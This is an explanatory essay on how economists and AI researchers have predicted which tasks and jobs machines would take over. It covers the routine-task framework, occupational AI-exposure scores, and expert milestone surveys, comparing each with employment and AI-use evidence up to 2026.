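They saw two obstacles in the hardest group. The first was getting the information into a computer, since a truck driver uses sights, sounds and the feel of the brake pedal. The second was stating what the driver does with it. Even a janitor entering an unfamiliar room has to use past experience with chairs to judge whether he is looking at a four-foot chair ten feet away or a 40-foot chair 100 feet away.

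The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the second obstacle in 1966: "We can know more than we can tell." Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words, and Autor called the limit it sets on programming "Polanyi's paradox." His examples were breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl, recognizing a bird species from a glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph and developing a hypothesis. He preferred this idea to Moravec's paradox because he thought it also explained why formal reasoning is easy to program. People invented logic and mathematics as explicit procedures, but their ability to see and move evolved.

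By 2014 engineers had two ways of dealing with the paradox. One was to control the environment so that the machine needed less flexibility. In warehouses that used robots from Kiva, which Amazon had bought in 2012, the robots carried whole shelves across a level floor and people handled the goods. Autor put Google's driverless car in the same group, likening it to "a train running on invisible tracks." The car compared what its sensors detected with detailed maps that people had prepared, and handed control to a human when the road did not match.

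The other way was machine learning, in which a program infers how to do a task from examples. Nobody can list the features that all chairs share, but a program can learn to recognize most chairs from a large set of labeled pictures. Autor reported that some computer scientists expected machine learning to match or exceed human abilities as computing power and data grew, while others thought it would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. He wrote that the challenges in tasks requiring flexibility, judgment and common sense "remain immense."

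### The non-routine examples since 2003

**Driving.** In March 2004 the best entrant in a US military contest for driverless vehicles covered about seven miles of a 142-mile desert course. Five vehicles finished a similar course in October 2005. Susskind dates the framework's first failure to 2005, though he concedes that the early cars had little autonomy. The desert also had no oncoming traffic, and left turns remained a problem for much longer. Eponymous Pickle's *Avoiding Left Turns* (2017) relays a prediction by Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, that safe driverless left turns would take another five to ten years to perfect.

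Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By April 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities, where left turns across traffic are common. The cars still rely on detailed maps and operate only in areas the company has chosen, so Autor's remark about invisible tracks still partly applies. But they also deal with pedestrians and other drivers that no map contains, which is the part of driving Levy and Murnane found hard to imagine automating.

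Trucks came later, in spring 2025, when the American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although it said the system did not need one. Driving a truck on a known highway is therefore feasible, but a trucker's job also includes other roads, loading docks and breakdowns.

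Cleaning is the non-routine example for which the framework's original prediction has held up best. Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002, a year before the framework appeared, and larger machines now scrub the floors of shops and airports, but a machine doesn't need hands to clean a floor. A janitor also empties bins, wipes desks and cleans toilets in rooms that differ from one another. These tasks need the kind of manual skill that robots still struggle with when folding laundry.

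**Medical diagnosis.** Susskind (2018), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, cites a 2017 Stanford system that judged from photographs whether a skin blemish was cancerous as accurately as dermatologists did. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. Microsoft reported in June 2025 that an AI system had correctly diagnosed about 85% of 304 difficult published cases, against 20% for doctors working without colleagues or reference books. Someone had already examined those patients and recorded the findings, so the test did not cover Levy and Murnane's example of a doctor noticing that a patient avoids eye contact or breaks off a sentence.

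By 2018, according to Susskind, most major law firms used software to assemble standard documents. Language models can now write a full brief, though sometimes badly. In June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Autor's MIT Economics research page has since listed a three-month field experiment, dated October 2026, that tests whether AI assistance in patent drafting enhances or erodes expertise.

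The AI systems that broke old ciphers and proved famous conjectures in 2026 had to form and test hypotheses. But that work happens entirely on a computer, whereas many laboratory experiments still require manual work.

**Persuading and selling.** Thomas Costello and two fellow psychologists reported in 2024 that a short conversation with a language model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. This is persuasion in the ordinary sense, though changing someone's mind in an experiment is different from selling them something.

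The evidence is thinnest for managing others. Software has assigned work to people for years. In the Kiva warehouses that Autor described, it directed stockers where to put each item and used a laser pointer to show packers what to pick. Managers also hire people, settle disputes and take responsibility for the results, which scheduling software does not do.

The authors also misjudged some tasks in the other direction. They listed picking as routine manual work that computers would largely take over, but in 2014 Autor wrote that no robot could replace the people who picked goods from warehouse shelves. One of their examples of a task beyond computers was out of date when they published it. Yann LeCun and colleagues had reported in 1998 that their neural network, a program that learns from examples, was reading several million checks a day for banks.

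### Rules that people do not follow

Economists have offered two explanations for the automation of non-routine tasks. In 2014, Autor proposed that learning programs infer rules that people apply but cannot state, which would mean the tasks were routine all along.

Susskind argues that many machines follow rules unlike those of any person. The Stanford skin system searched for patterns in 129,450 past cases, and there is no reason to think a dermatologist's judgment works the same way. In a 2016 game that it won against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a move that human players traditionally considered bad. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself for three days, without any record of human games. If a machine does not have to copy a person's method, it does not matter whether the person can describe that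 method.

This explains the boundary's failure better than the first explanation does, and it also applies in cases where the first is true. Language models learn from human writing and may well pick up some rules that writers follow without knowing it, but nobody had to state those rules. Turing had made much the same point when he distinguished rules of conduct from laws of behavior.

Susskind proposed replacing "routine" with "routinisable," meaning that some set of rules would let a machine do the task, whether or not people use those rules. He added that the set of routinisable tasks changes over time. This corrects the mistake but loses the framework's main attraction, which was that an economist could at least try to judge from a job description whether a worker could explain the task. Nobody can tell from the description whether a machine will be able to do the task some other way,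 so the new term mostly labels tasks that machines can already do.

### What the authors claimed

The framework can be defended as a description of the computers of its day. The 2003 paper says that the need for explicit instructions was a binding constraint "at present," and that non-routine cognitive tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerization. A footnote mentions neural networks as a technology under development that had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Susskind acknowledges these qualifications. He also distinguishes a weak reading of the framework, that machines are better at routine tasks than at non-routine ones, from a strong reading, that they cannot do non-routine tasks at all. He writes that economists used both but mostly built the strong one into their models.

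The defense works for the 2003 paper, which set out to explain the past, but it is less convincing for what followed. Levy and Murnane knew about learning programs in 2005 and counted neural networks among the ways to find rules, yet they still judged the left turn and the legal brief to be beyond such programs. They qualified that judgment with "at least today", but they also used it to advise schools on what to teach children, who would be working for decades. Such advice needs a boundary that lasts, and they gave no date by which it might move. If the framework is read as a claim about what computers would be unable to do for the foreseeable future, it was wrong about driving and much of the cognitive work on its list within about twenty years.

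The weak reading does better, since computers took over calculation and record-keeping long before diagnosis or driving. But it doesn't predict the order of progress among non-routine tasks, where most of the change since 2003 has taken place. For example, the framework gave no reason to expect that a machine would be able to draft a legal brief before it could clean an office.

Autor no longer treats explicit rules as the limit on automation. His 2026 lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, use Polanyi's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge to explain how AI differs from traditional computing. Autor and Thompson write that the need for explicit instruction "was a binding constraint," nearly the 2003 wording but in the past tense, and that AI avoids it by learning from examples. In their new framework, the effect on wages depends on whether automation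 removes the expert or the inexpert parts of a job, so applying it requires knowing which tasks AI can do. They say they cannot predict exactly which occupations will thrive. Other economists have tried to fill that gap by rating every occupation's exposure to AI.

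## Job exposure scores compared with employment and AI use

An exposure score rates how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or speed up. The best-known scores come from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013). Frey and Osborne argued that automation was no longer limited to tasks that could be written as explicit rules, because programs could learn patterns from large amounts of data. In their view, engineers could already automate almost any task that avoided three "engineering bottlenecks": perceiving and handling irregular objects, creativity, and social intelligence. They estimated that 47% of American workers were in jobs at high risk of automation within "perhaps a decade or two".

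### From 70 occupations to 47% of jobs

Frey and Osborne reached this figure in five steps:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, choosing the ones they felt most confident about. An occupation counted as automatable only if existing equipment, given enough data, could do all of its tasks.
2. They picked nine O*NET ratings to represent the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stood for creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence.
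3. They trained a classifier, a program that learned from the 70 examples how the labels varied with the nine ratings.
4. They ran the classifier on 702 occupations, including the original 70, to get a probability of automation for each.
5. They called a probability above 0.7 high risk and one below 0.3 low risk, then counted the workers in each group. The shares were 47% high, 19% medium and 33% low.

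The classifier turns an occupation's nine ratings into a single number *f*, and converts that into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*)).

Occupations with similar ratings get similar values of *f*. If an occupation resembles none of the 70, *f* moves toward zero and the probability moves toward one-half. A score near one-half can therefore mean either that the job is a borderline case or that few of the 70 occupations resemble it.

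Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labeled occupations and predicting the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation from each class, it ranked the one labeled automatable higher about 89% of the time. This showed that the classifier could reproduce the researchers' opinions, but not that the opinions were right. Its results also differed from some of the labels, which Frey and Osborne intended as a way of correcting mistakes. For example, they had labeled waiters as not automatable, but the classifier gave waiters a 0.94 probability of being automatable.

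Arntz and colleagues (2016) objected in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* that people with the same job title do different work. They kept Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities, but used American responses to an international survey to estimate how these varied with workers' tasks, education, pay and other characteristics. They then predicted a probability for each worker, and only 9% of American workers had one of 70% or higher.

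The number fell because many workers in high-risk occupations also did tasks that Arntz and colleagues considered hard to automate. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of these clerks worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople had a 92% probability, but only 4% of them worked with neither.

The 9% estimate starts from the same 70 labels, so it is not an independent estimate of what machines could do. The statistical method may also explain part of the drop. A model like this predicts an average for workers with given characteristics, and averages tend to be less extreme than individual values, so fewer workers pass the 70% cutoff.

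### Four later scores

Later researchers mostly scored tasks or abilities instead of whole jobs. *What can machine learning do?* (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, 2017) discusses which tasks suit machine learning and proposes a rubric for judging them. The rubric has 23 questions with answers from 1 to 5, according to the Hoover Institution's *How Will Machine Learning Transform Labor Market*. One question is whether it matters that the output seems to come from a human. *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018) applied the rubric to 18,156 O*NET tasks, using ratings from online workers. It found that most occupations include some suitable tasks, but machine learning could take over few occupations completely. Concierges and mechanical drafters scored high, and massage therapists and archaeologists scored low.

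Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and two colleagues began with AI benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure progress. Online workers judged whether each of ten AI applications, such as image recognition or language modeling, was related to each of 52 human abilities in O*NET. An occupation's score is the average for its abilities, weighted by how much the job needs each one. In the 2021 version, genetic counselors, financial examiners and actuaries scored near the top and dancers near the bottom. Because the applications were rated separately, the team could release a version in 2023 that counted only language modeling.

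The economist Michael Webb scored jobs by how often their tasks matched AI patents. His program extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose disease", from the patents and looked for similar pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. In his 2019 results, clinical laboratory technicians and chemical engineers scored high, while mail carriers and performers scored low. Webb also scored jobs separately for robots and ordinary software, using patents for those technologies. His method needs no expert opinion about what AI can do, but it assumes that inventors patent what they will be able to build.

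In 2023 Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and three colleagues asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, one-half in the usual version if it would need extra software or the ability to process images, and 0 otherwise. People who had worked with language models rated the tasks, and so did GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Mathematicians and accountants were among the most exposed. This is the clearest definition of the four, but Eloundou and colleagues wrote it after seeing what language models could do, so less was left to predict.

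### Computer programmers under each score

Frey and Osborne expected algorithms to eventually write programs better than people do. Yet their classifier gave computer programmers a 0.48 probability of automation, almost exactly what it gives with no information. In a review of such scores, Epoch AI reported how several rated the kinds of work that AI had already sped up in case studies, including software engineering.

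| Score | What it starts from | Rating of programming |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Labels for 70 occupations | Medium risk (0.48) |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2016 | Tasks that workers report | None, since the survey identified only broad groups of jobs |
| Suitability rubric, 2018 | 23 questions about each task | Generally less exposed |
| Webb, 2019 | AI patents | High |
| Felten, 2021 | AI benchmarks | High |
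| Eloundou, 2023 | Whether a language model halves the time | High |

Webb and Felten both correctly rated programming as highly exposed before language models were much use for it. In a 2022 case study, programmers with an AI assistant built a simple web server 55% faster than those without one. A study of a similar tool inside Google found a gain of only 6%, on a different measure of speed. In 2025 and 2026, 81% of American programmers in one survey used generative AI at work.

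Across all occupations, the scores agree very little. Epoch AI compared the AI scores whose data were public, which excluded Eloundou's. The best match was between the suitability rubric and an earlier version of Felten's score, where one score accounted for only 8% of the variation in the other (a correlation of about 0.28). Other pairs of AI scores were uncorrelated. Economists have suggested that each score captures a different part of AI exposure. Even if so, someone deciding which workers to retrain would get a different list from each score.

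The AI scores generally rate managers and professionals as more exposed than older measures of automation did. Frey and Osborne, by contrast, had predicted that computers would mainly replace low-wage workers in the near future.

### Frey and Osborne's order in 2026

Frey and Osborne wrote that their probabilities could be seen "as a rough timeline", which makes them a prediction of the order in which jobs would be automated. They expected automation to reach transport, office and factory jobs first, then slow while engineers worked on perception and manipulation, and reach creative and social jobs last.

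Under their strict standard, a machine must be able to do every task in a job, and too few occupations have reached that point to score the predicted order. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) allows a looser comparison. For that paper, three language models rated how much of each occupation's work AI could do at four stages: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models, and agents that carry out tasks by themselves. The table shows how far some occupations rose on the paper's 100-point scale from the first stage to the last.

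| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Rise in exposure (points) | Workers who use generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roofers | 0.90 | 9.5 | No figure |
| Dishwashers | 0.77 | 9.0 | No figure |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 0.69 | 11.4 | 11% |
| Medical transcriptionists | 0.89 | 57.9 | No figure |
| Proofreaders | 0.84 | 59.2 | No figure |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | 64.7 | 81% |
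| Software developers | 0.04 to 0.13 | 57.1 | 79% |
| Database administrators | 0.03 | 58.8 | 64% |

Frey and Osborne were right about transcriptionists and proofreaders. But they rated roofers and dishwashers as far easier to automate than software developers, and so far AI has moved into software much faster than into roofing or dishwashing. The rises are language models' judgments, though the available survey figures show the same pattern.

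Frey and Osborne's main mistake was expecting progress in handling objects to open more jobs to automation before progress in creativity did. They gave mathematicians a 0.047 probability of automation because the job requires original ideas, and cited chatbots' failure to pass for human as evidence that social intelligence was hard. AI systems have since proved famous conjectures and learned to hold fluent conversations, while robots still struggle with laundry. Frey and Osborne were right that handling objects would remain hard, but their nine ratings gave it so little weight that roofers still received a high probability of automation.

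### Employment in exposed jobs

Employment is an indirect test, because Frey and Osborne said they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear. In 2021, OECD economists Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez reported on employment in 21 countries, using automation-risk ratings derived from Frey and Osborne's labels. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and by 18% in low-risk ones.

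A simpler theory might have predicted automation as well as Frey and Osborne's 2013 scores did. Epoch AI describes studies that used an O*NET survey question about how automated a job is. Jobs with high scores became more automated, but the scores added no information once the analysts accounted for simpler facts, such as whether a machine sets the pace of the work. Economists knew long before 2013 that machine-paced jobs were susceptible to automation.

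In 2020, the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues studied online job advertisements and found that companies whose work was more exposed to AI advertised more AI jobs and fewer of the exposed jobs. The result held with Webb's and Felten's scores, but less reliably with the suitability rubric. It is a poor basis for choosing between the three scores, because it can appear with all of them even though they rate largely different occupations as exposed.

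Dominski and colleagues followed American employment from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026. They compared occupations whose exposure had risen by different amounts but whose workers were similar in age, education and other respects. Total employment fell by about 2% for each extra 12 points of exposure, which is roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computer job. That decline is too small to distinguish from no change, but the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8%. This pattern did not appear between 2017 and 2022.

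The drop came mostly from office and customer service jobs and from young people without a college degree. Unemployment among young workers in these occupations did not rise, which suggests that employers hired fewer people rather than laying off workers. College graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same occupations. Computer jobs contributed little to the drop, although AI had advanced most in that field.

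The office jobs fit Frey and Osborne's first wave, but the computer jobs suggest that exposure does not reliably predict job losses. AI that speeds up part of a job can make the worker more valuable. Dominski and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the changes. Many exposed jobs can be done from home, and when the researchers adjusted for how common remote work was in each occupation, the decline among young workers shrank by up to half.

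### Predicted exposure and observed use

Dominski and colleagues also compared several exposure scores with a survey that asked American workers whether they used generative AI at work. Across 141 occupations, an average of 45% of workers said they did.

| Score | Correlation with reported use |
|---|---|
| Exposure to machine learning before generative AI | −0.01 |
| Exposure to chatbots | 0.40 |
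| Exposure to AI agents | 0.57 |
| Rise in exposure from the first stage to the last | 0.71 |
| Felten's score for language modeling, 2023 | 0.70 |
| Eloundou's score, 2023 | 0.73 |

Exposure to the machine learning of the 2010s does not explain who uses generative AI. Language models produced this exposure score in 2026, looking back, so the result does not test any forecast made before ChatGPT. If the same had been true of scores published at the time, a government that used them to prepare workers for AI would have done no better than chance at identifying future users. Felten's method did well once the researchers knew which kind of AI to count, which suggests that foreseeing the technology was harder than matching it to jobs.

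AI companies can also observe use directly. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, matched conversations with its model Claude to O*NET tasks. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, compared the results with Eloundou's scores and found a correlation of 0.64 across 756 occupations. The agreement is partly built in, because Massenkoff and McCrory counted a task only if Eloundou and colleagues had rated it as at least partly exposed, no matter how often people used Claude for it.

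A fairer test looks only at the tasks that passed this filter. In pairs where only one task had enough Claude use to count, Eloundou's scores ranked that task higher 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A newer set of ratings, which Mouchel and colleagues collected from seven language models, did so 64% to 67% of the time. So Eloundou's scores separate broad kinds of work fairly well but give almost no guidance about which exposed tasks people will bring to Claude.

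Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft studied 200,000 conversations from 2024 with the company's Copilot chatbot. People mostly wanted help with gathering information and writing. The occupations where Copilot seemed most applicable were largely the ones that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as exposed, and the study used no filter that would have guaranteed this agreement. Tomlinson's team also sorted O*NET tasks into physical and non-physical ones. Mouchel and colleagues report that when one task of each kind is compared, the non-physical task has the higher Eloundou exposure score about 82% of the time.

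None of this shows directly which tasks AI can do, since use also depends on cost, law and habit. Frey and Osborne noted that cheap labor can keep a machine out of a workplace, and that in 2013 California and Nevada were still changing their laws to allow driverless cars. Anthropic's data may also miss lawyers' use of specialized legal products. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched had enough Claude use to count, and AI can surely help with more.

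People use AI for some tasks that do not meet Eloundou's definition of feasibility, which requires AI to at least halve the time a task takes. In one version of Mouchel and colleagues' ratings, nearly a quarter of the tasks with observed Claude use did not meet that threshold. Most involved some drafting or paperwork, but the slowest part of the job was something else. The high correlations may also simply reflect that people who work at computers are more likely to use AI. A score that only identified desk jobs might correlate with AI use nearly as well.

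### How the rating choices change the answer

Eloundou and colleagues gave half credit to tasks that would need extra software or image processing. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the first group's results with other weights and counted the American workers in occupations that scored above 0.5. The count was 5.5 million with no credit for such tasks, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. Measurements of AI cannot settle which weight is right, because choosing one means deciding how much an unbuilt product should count today.

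The ratings also depend on the model that makes them. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to rate the same 1,100 combinations of tasks and occupations, using the same instructions. The share of British jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1% with one model to 38% with another. The models agreed much more closely on the order, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. However, they may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is only limited evidence that the order is correct.

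The choice of ratings can change the conclusions of research that uses exposure scores. Henseke and colleagues found that online job postings had fallen in more exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release, whichever of nine sets of ratings they used. But after they accounted for remote work, higher exposure was associated with more postings under seven sets of ratings and slightly fewer under the other two.

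In an earlier paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), Mouchel and colleagues found that more than 20% of labels from the same model changed when they varied only the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. When they gave the models news articles and research summaries about each task, and instructions on how to reason, fewer than 1.6% changed. More consistent labels are not necessarily more accurate, but human judges preferred the evidence-based labels in over 72% of the cases where the two methods gave different labels.

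The ranking of occupations by exposure is thus more dependable than the number of exposed workers, as long as the raters follow the same method. None of these scores indicates when AI will be able to do a task. Among the methods Epoch AI reviewed, only surveys of AI experts' forecasts gave dates.

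## AI researchers' milestone rankings since 2016

The best-known dated forecasts for individual tasks, including those for folding laundry and the Putnam math competition, come from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. They asked when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, from sorting long lists of numbers to writing a bestselling novel. Each researcher received four tasks at random, and every task got at least 24 answers.

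The researchers estimated when each task would become feasible, not when anyone would do it, and these dates put the tasks in order. They did not have to explain why one task was harder than another.

### One survey, three counts

Half of the researchers estimated how many years it would be until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two wordings are logically equivalent, but the second tends to produce later forecasts. For example, the first group's median estimate was ten years for a 50% chance that AI could compose a song good enough for the US Top 40. The second group should have put the chance within ten years at about 50%, but its median answer was 27.5%.

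The number of tasks that should have been feasible by mid-2026 therefore depends on which answers one uses:

| Answers used | Tasks with at least an even chance within ten years |
|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 28 |
| Both wordings pooled | 20 |
| Chance within ten years | 16 |

Levermore listed the medians used for the first count. For the second, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. They pooled the two groups because it was unclear from earlier research which wording produces more accurate forecasts.

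Pooling the groups removes eight tasks, but six of them have pooled medians between 10.2 and 12.4 years, just above the ten-year cutoff. The first count also depends heavily on round-number answers, since 15 of its 28 medians are exactly ten years. The median changes most, from 8.5 to 17.6 years, for beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played.

The wording of a question may change the predicted order of tasks as well as their predicted dates. The first group expected AI to write a good high-school history essay (7 years) before it could turn a video of a scene into a realistic video from a different angle (10 years). The second group gave AI a 25% chance of writing the essay within ten years and a 50% chance of producing the video. Only about 20 people answered each version of these questions, so the reversal could be due to chance.

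The survey's definition also gives a laboratory up to a year to build what is feasible, so a task that became feasible on schedule in mid-2026 might not appear in public until mid-2027. Only 13 of the 28 tasks had median forecasts short enough for that extra year to have passed by December 2026.

### The score in February 2023

Levermore scored the first group's answers six and a half years after the survey. He allowed one year for building and announcing a system, so he used the forecasts for the first five and a half years. He judged that AI had publicly done 10 of the 32 tasks, while the forecasts implied about 9. Some of the judgments were subjective, and he thought the true number could be from 7 to 15.

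The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29, so the researchers had judged the overall pace well. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that the researchers could tell which areas of AI would advance fastest.

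That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 0.31 came from a single random shuffle. Levermore had rounded every forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, which put 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%. Shuffling those forecasts many times would give an average score of about 0.27. Spreading the researchers' expected total evenly, so that every task had a 9-in-32 chance, would have scored better still, at 0.22. The researchers' task-by-task forecasts beat that by less than 0.01, although the rounding probably made their score slightly worse.

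### What AI has done since then

AI soon managed some of the language tasks that Levermore marked as unmet. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that its GPT-4 model had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, an American high-school test that includes essays. Language models can also now translate between major languages about as well as an untrained bilingual person, which was another of the survey's tasks.

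One milestone in the survey was a two-legged robot beating the fastest human runners over 5 kilometers of city streets. In April 2025, the winner of Beijing's first half marathon for humanoid robots took 2 hours and 40 minutes. A year later, a robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to the organizers, about seven minutes faster than the human world record. At that pace it would cover 5 kilometers in just under 12 minutes, which no person has done. The robots ran on a separate track and over a longer course than the survey described, so the result doesn't exactly meet the milestone, but a robot could very likely win the shorter race too.

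Robots' hands have improved less than their legs. No robot is known to have met the laundry milestone, which the researchers in 2016 had expected well before the race. The LEGO task required a robot to assemble any set from its instructions without specialized hardware. In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had robot arms build small models from eight types of basic brick, using a gripping tool made for LEGO. These models were much simpler than a boxed set with hundreds of different pieces.

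Game milestones are harder to judge. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues counted two as met: poker in 2019, when the program Pluribus beat top professionals, and Atari in 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark. Levermore agreed about poker but marked Atari as unmet. The survey had asked about all Atari games, but Agent57 was tested only on the standard set of 57.

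DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.2% of StarCraft II players in 2019, but it received data from the game's software rather than video of the screen, and it did not reliably beat the very best players. A well-funded laboratory might now be able to build a system that does so from video, and one that beats the best players at Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult. But the leading laboratories have mostly moved on from such games to language models, so the lack of a public win is weak evidence that these tasks are infeasible.

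Two of the tasks with the longest waits are also doubtful. No novel known to be written by AI has made the *New York Times* bestseller list. In a 2025 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, readers preferred imitations of an author by AI models trained on that author's books to imitations by trained writers, but the passages were only a few hundred words long.

The theorem task required AI to routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals, and to come up with those theorems itself. AI has clearly met the first requirement. As Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. But people had posed that problem, and it is less clear whether AI routinely comes up with worthwhile theorems itself.

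The table shows the first group's median and the second group's estimated chance for 13 of the tasks.

| Task | Median wait from 2016 (years) | Chance within ten years | Status in December 2026 | Source for status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 70% | Met in 2019 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 4 | 90% | Doubtful: unmet in 2023, may be feasible | Levermore |
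| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video | 5 | 70% | Doubtful: unmet in 2023, may be feasible | Levermore |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 5.5 | 55% | Not met | DeGeurin |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 7 | 25% | Met in 2023 | OpenAI |
| Transcribe noisy, accented speech | 10 | 65% | Met by February 2023 | Levermore |
| Write simple Python code | 10 | 50% | Met by February 2023 | Levermore |
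| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 | 50% | Doubtful: sources disagree | Zhang and colleagues, Levermore |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 10 | 57.5% | Not met | Levermore, as of 2023 |
| Win a 5 km street race on two legs | 10 | 30% | Probably met in 2026 | Race organizers |
| Write a bestselling novel | 30 | 1% | Doubtful: no known case | Levermore, as of 2023 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 35 | 5% | Met in 2025 | Axiom |
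| Prove and generate top theorems | 50 | 5% | Doubtful: proofs met, choice of theorems unclear | Live Science |

### Pairs in the wrong order

Levermore judged which of the full list of 32 tasks AI had done as of February 2023. By those judgments, there were 162 pairs of tasks with different forecast dates in which AI had done one task but not the other. The first group's median forecasts put 105 of these pairs (65%) in the right order. Random guessing would get half of them right on average.

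The ranking has done worse since. If the essay, translation, Putnam and race tasks are added to Levermore's ten completed tasks, and every other task keeps the status he gave it, the ranking puts 113 pairs of tasks in the right order and 79 in the wrong order, or 59% right. If the theorem task also counts as completed, it puts 99 pairs in the right order and 96 in the wrong order, which is no better than guessing.

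In 43 of the 79 wrong pairs, the task that AI had not done was one of six video-game or Go tasks. In another 11, it was laundry or LEGO. Most of the remaining 25 involved phone banking or recognizing an object after seeing one picture of it, both of which AI may well be able to do by now. In 17 of the 79 pairs, the task that AI had done was the Putnam, which the researchers had expected to come later than the other task.

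These errors have different causes. Laundry-folding robots are behind the forecast even though companies are trying hard to build and sell them. In games, a missing result may only mean that nobody thought the task was worth funding. The forecast for competition mathematics is the clearest error, because AI undoubtedly reached that milestone, and did so about 25 years earlier than predicted.

The second group's answers allow a direct test of the ten-year forecasts, without rounding. The probabilities they gave for the 32 tasks add up to 12.9, and AI has done 14 by the count above, so the researchers again judged the pace well. But their Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every task a 40% chance, which is roughly their average.

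The score depends partly on doubtful cases. Counting Angry Birds as met would improve it to 0.23, while counting the theorem task as met would worsen it to 0.29. The answers were thus much better at predicting how many tasks AI would do than which ones.

The forecasts were too early for laundry and far too late for the Putnam, so a general bias in the researchers' outlook does not explain the errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field, but optimism would have made all the forecasts too early.

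### The surveys of 2019, 2022 and 2023

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues repeated 18 of the milestones in a survey of 296 researchers. They asked when AI would achieve each task in public, instead of when it would become feasible, which makes the forecasts easier to check but should also make the dates later. Yet 13 of the 18 dates moved earlier, including those for the Putnam (by 29 years), the bestselling novel (25 years) and top theorems (12 years). AI was not close to doing any of these three then, so the researchers had corrected part of their mistake about mathematics well before the results arrived.

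The method for combining the answers also changed. In the original analysis, the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2049, but the new method gave 2059 from the same answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts have to make judgment calls both when fitting a curve to each person's answers and when combining the curves. A ten-year difference between two analyses can therefore come from the method rather than from a change in what researchers expect.

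The next surveys were larger and returned to the original definition of feasible. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report answers from 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, with about 250 answers for each. Over the 14 months between the two surveys, which included the release of ChatGPT, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11, with an average change of only one year.

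Compared with 2016, researchers in 2023 gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks and earlier dates for three. The survey method partly explains why the forecasts look more pessimistic. The surveys kept asking about tasks that AI had already done, and the analysts fitted curves that start at the survey date. Poker therefore got a date after 2023, although Pluribus had won at it in 2019. The researchers even expected poker slightly later than Angry Birds.

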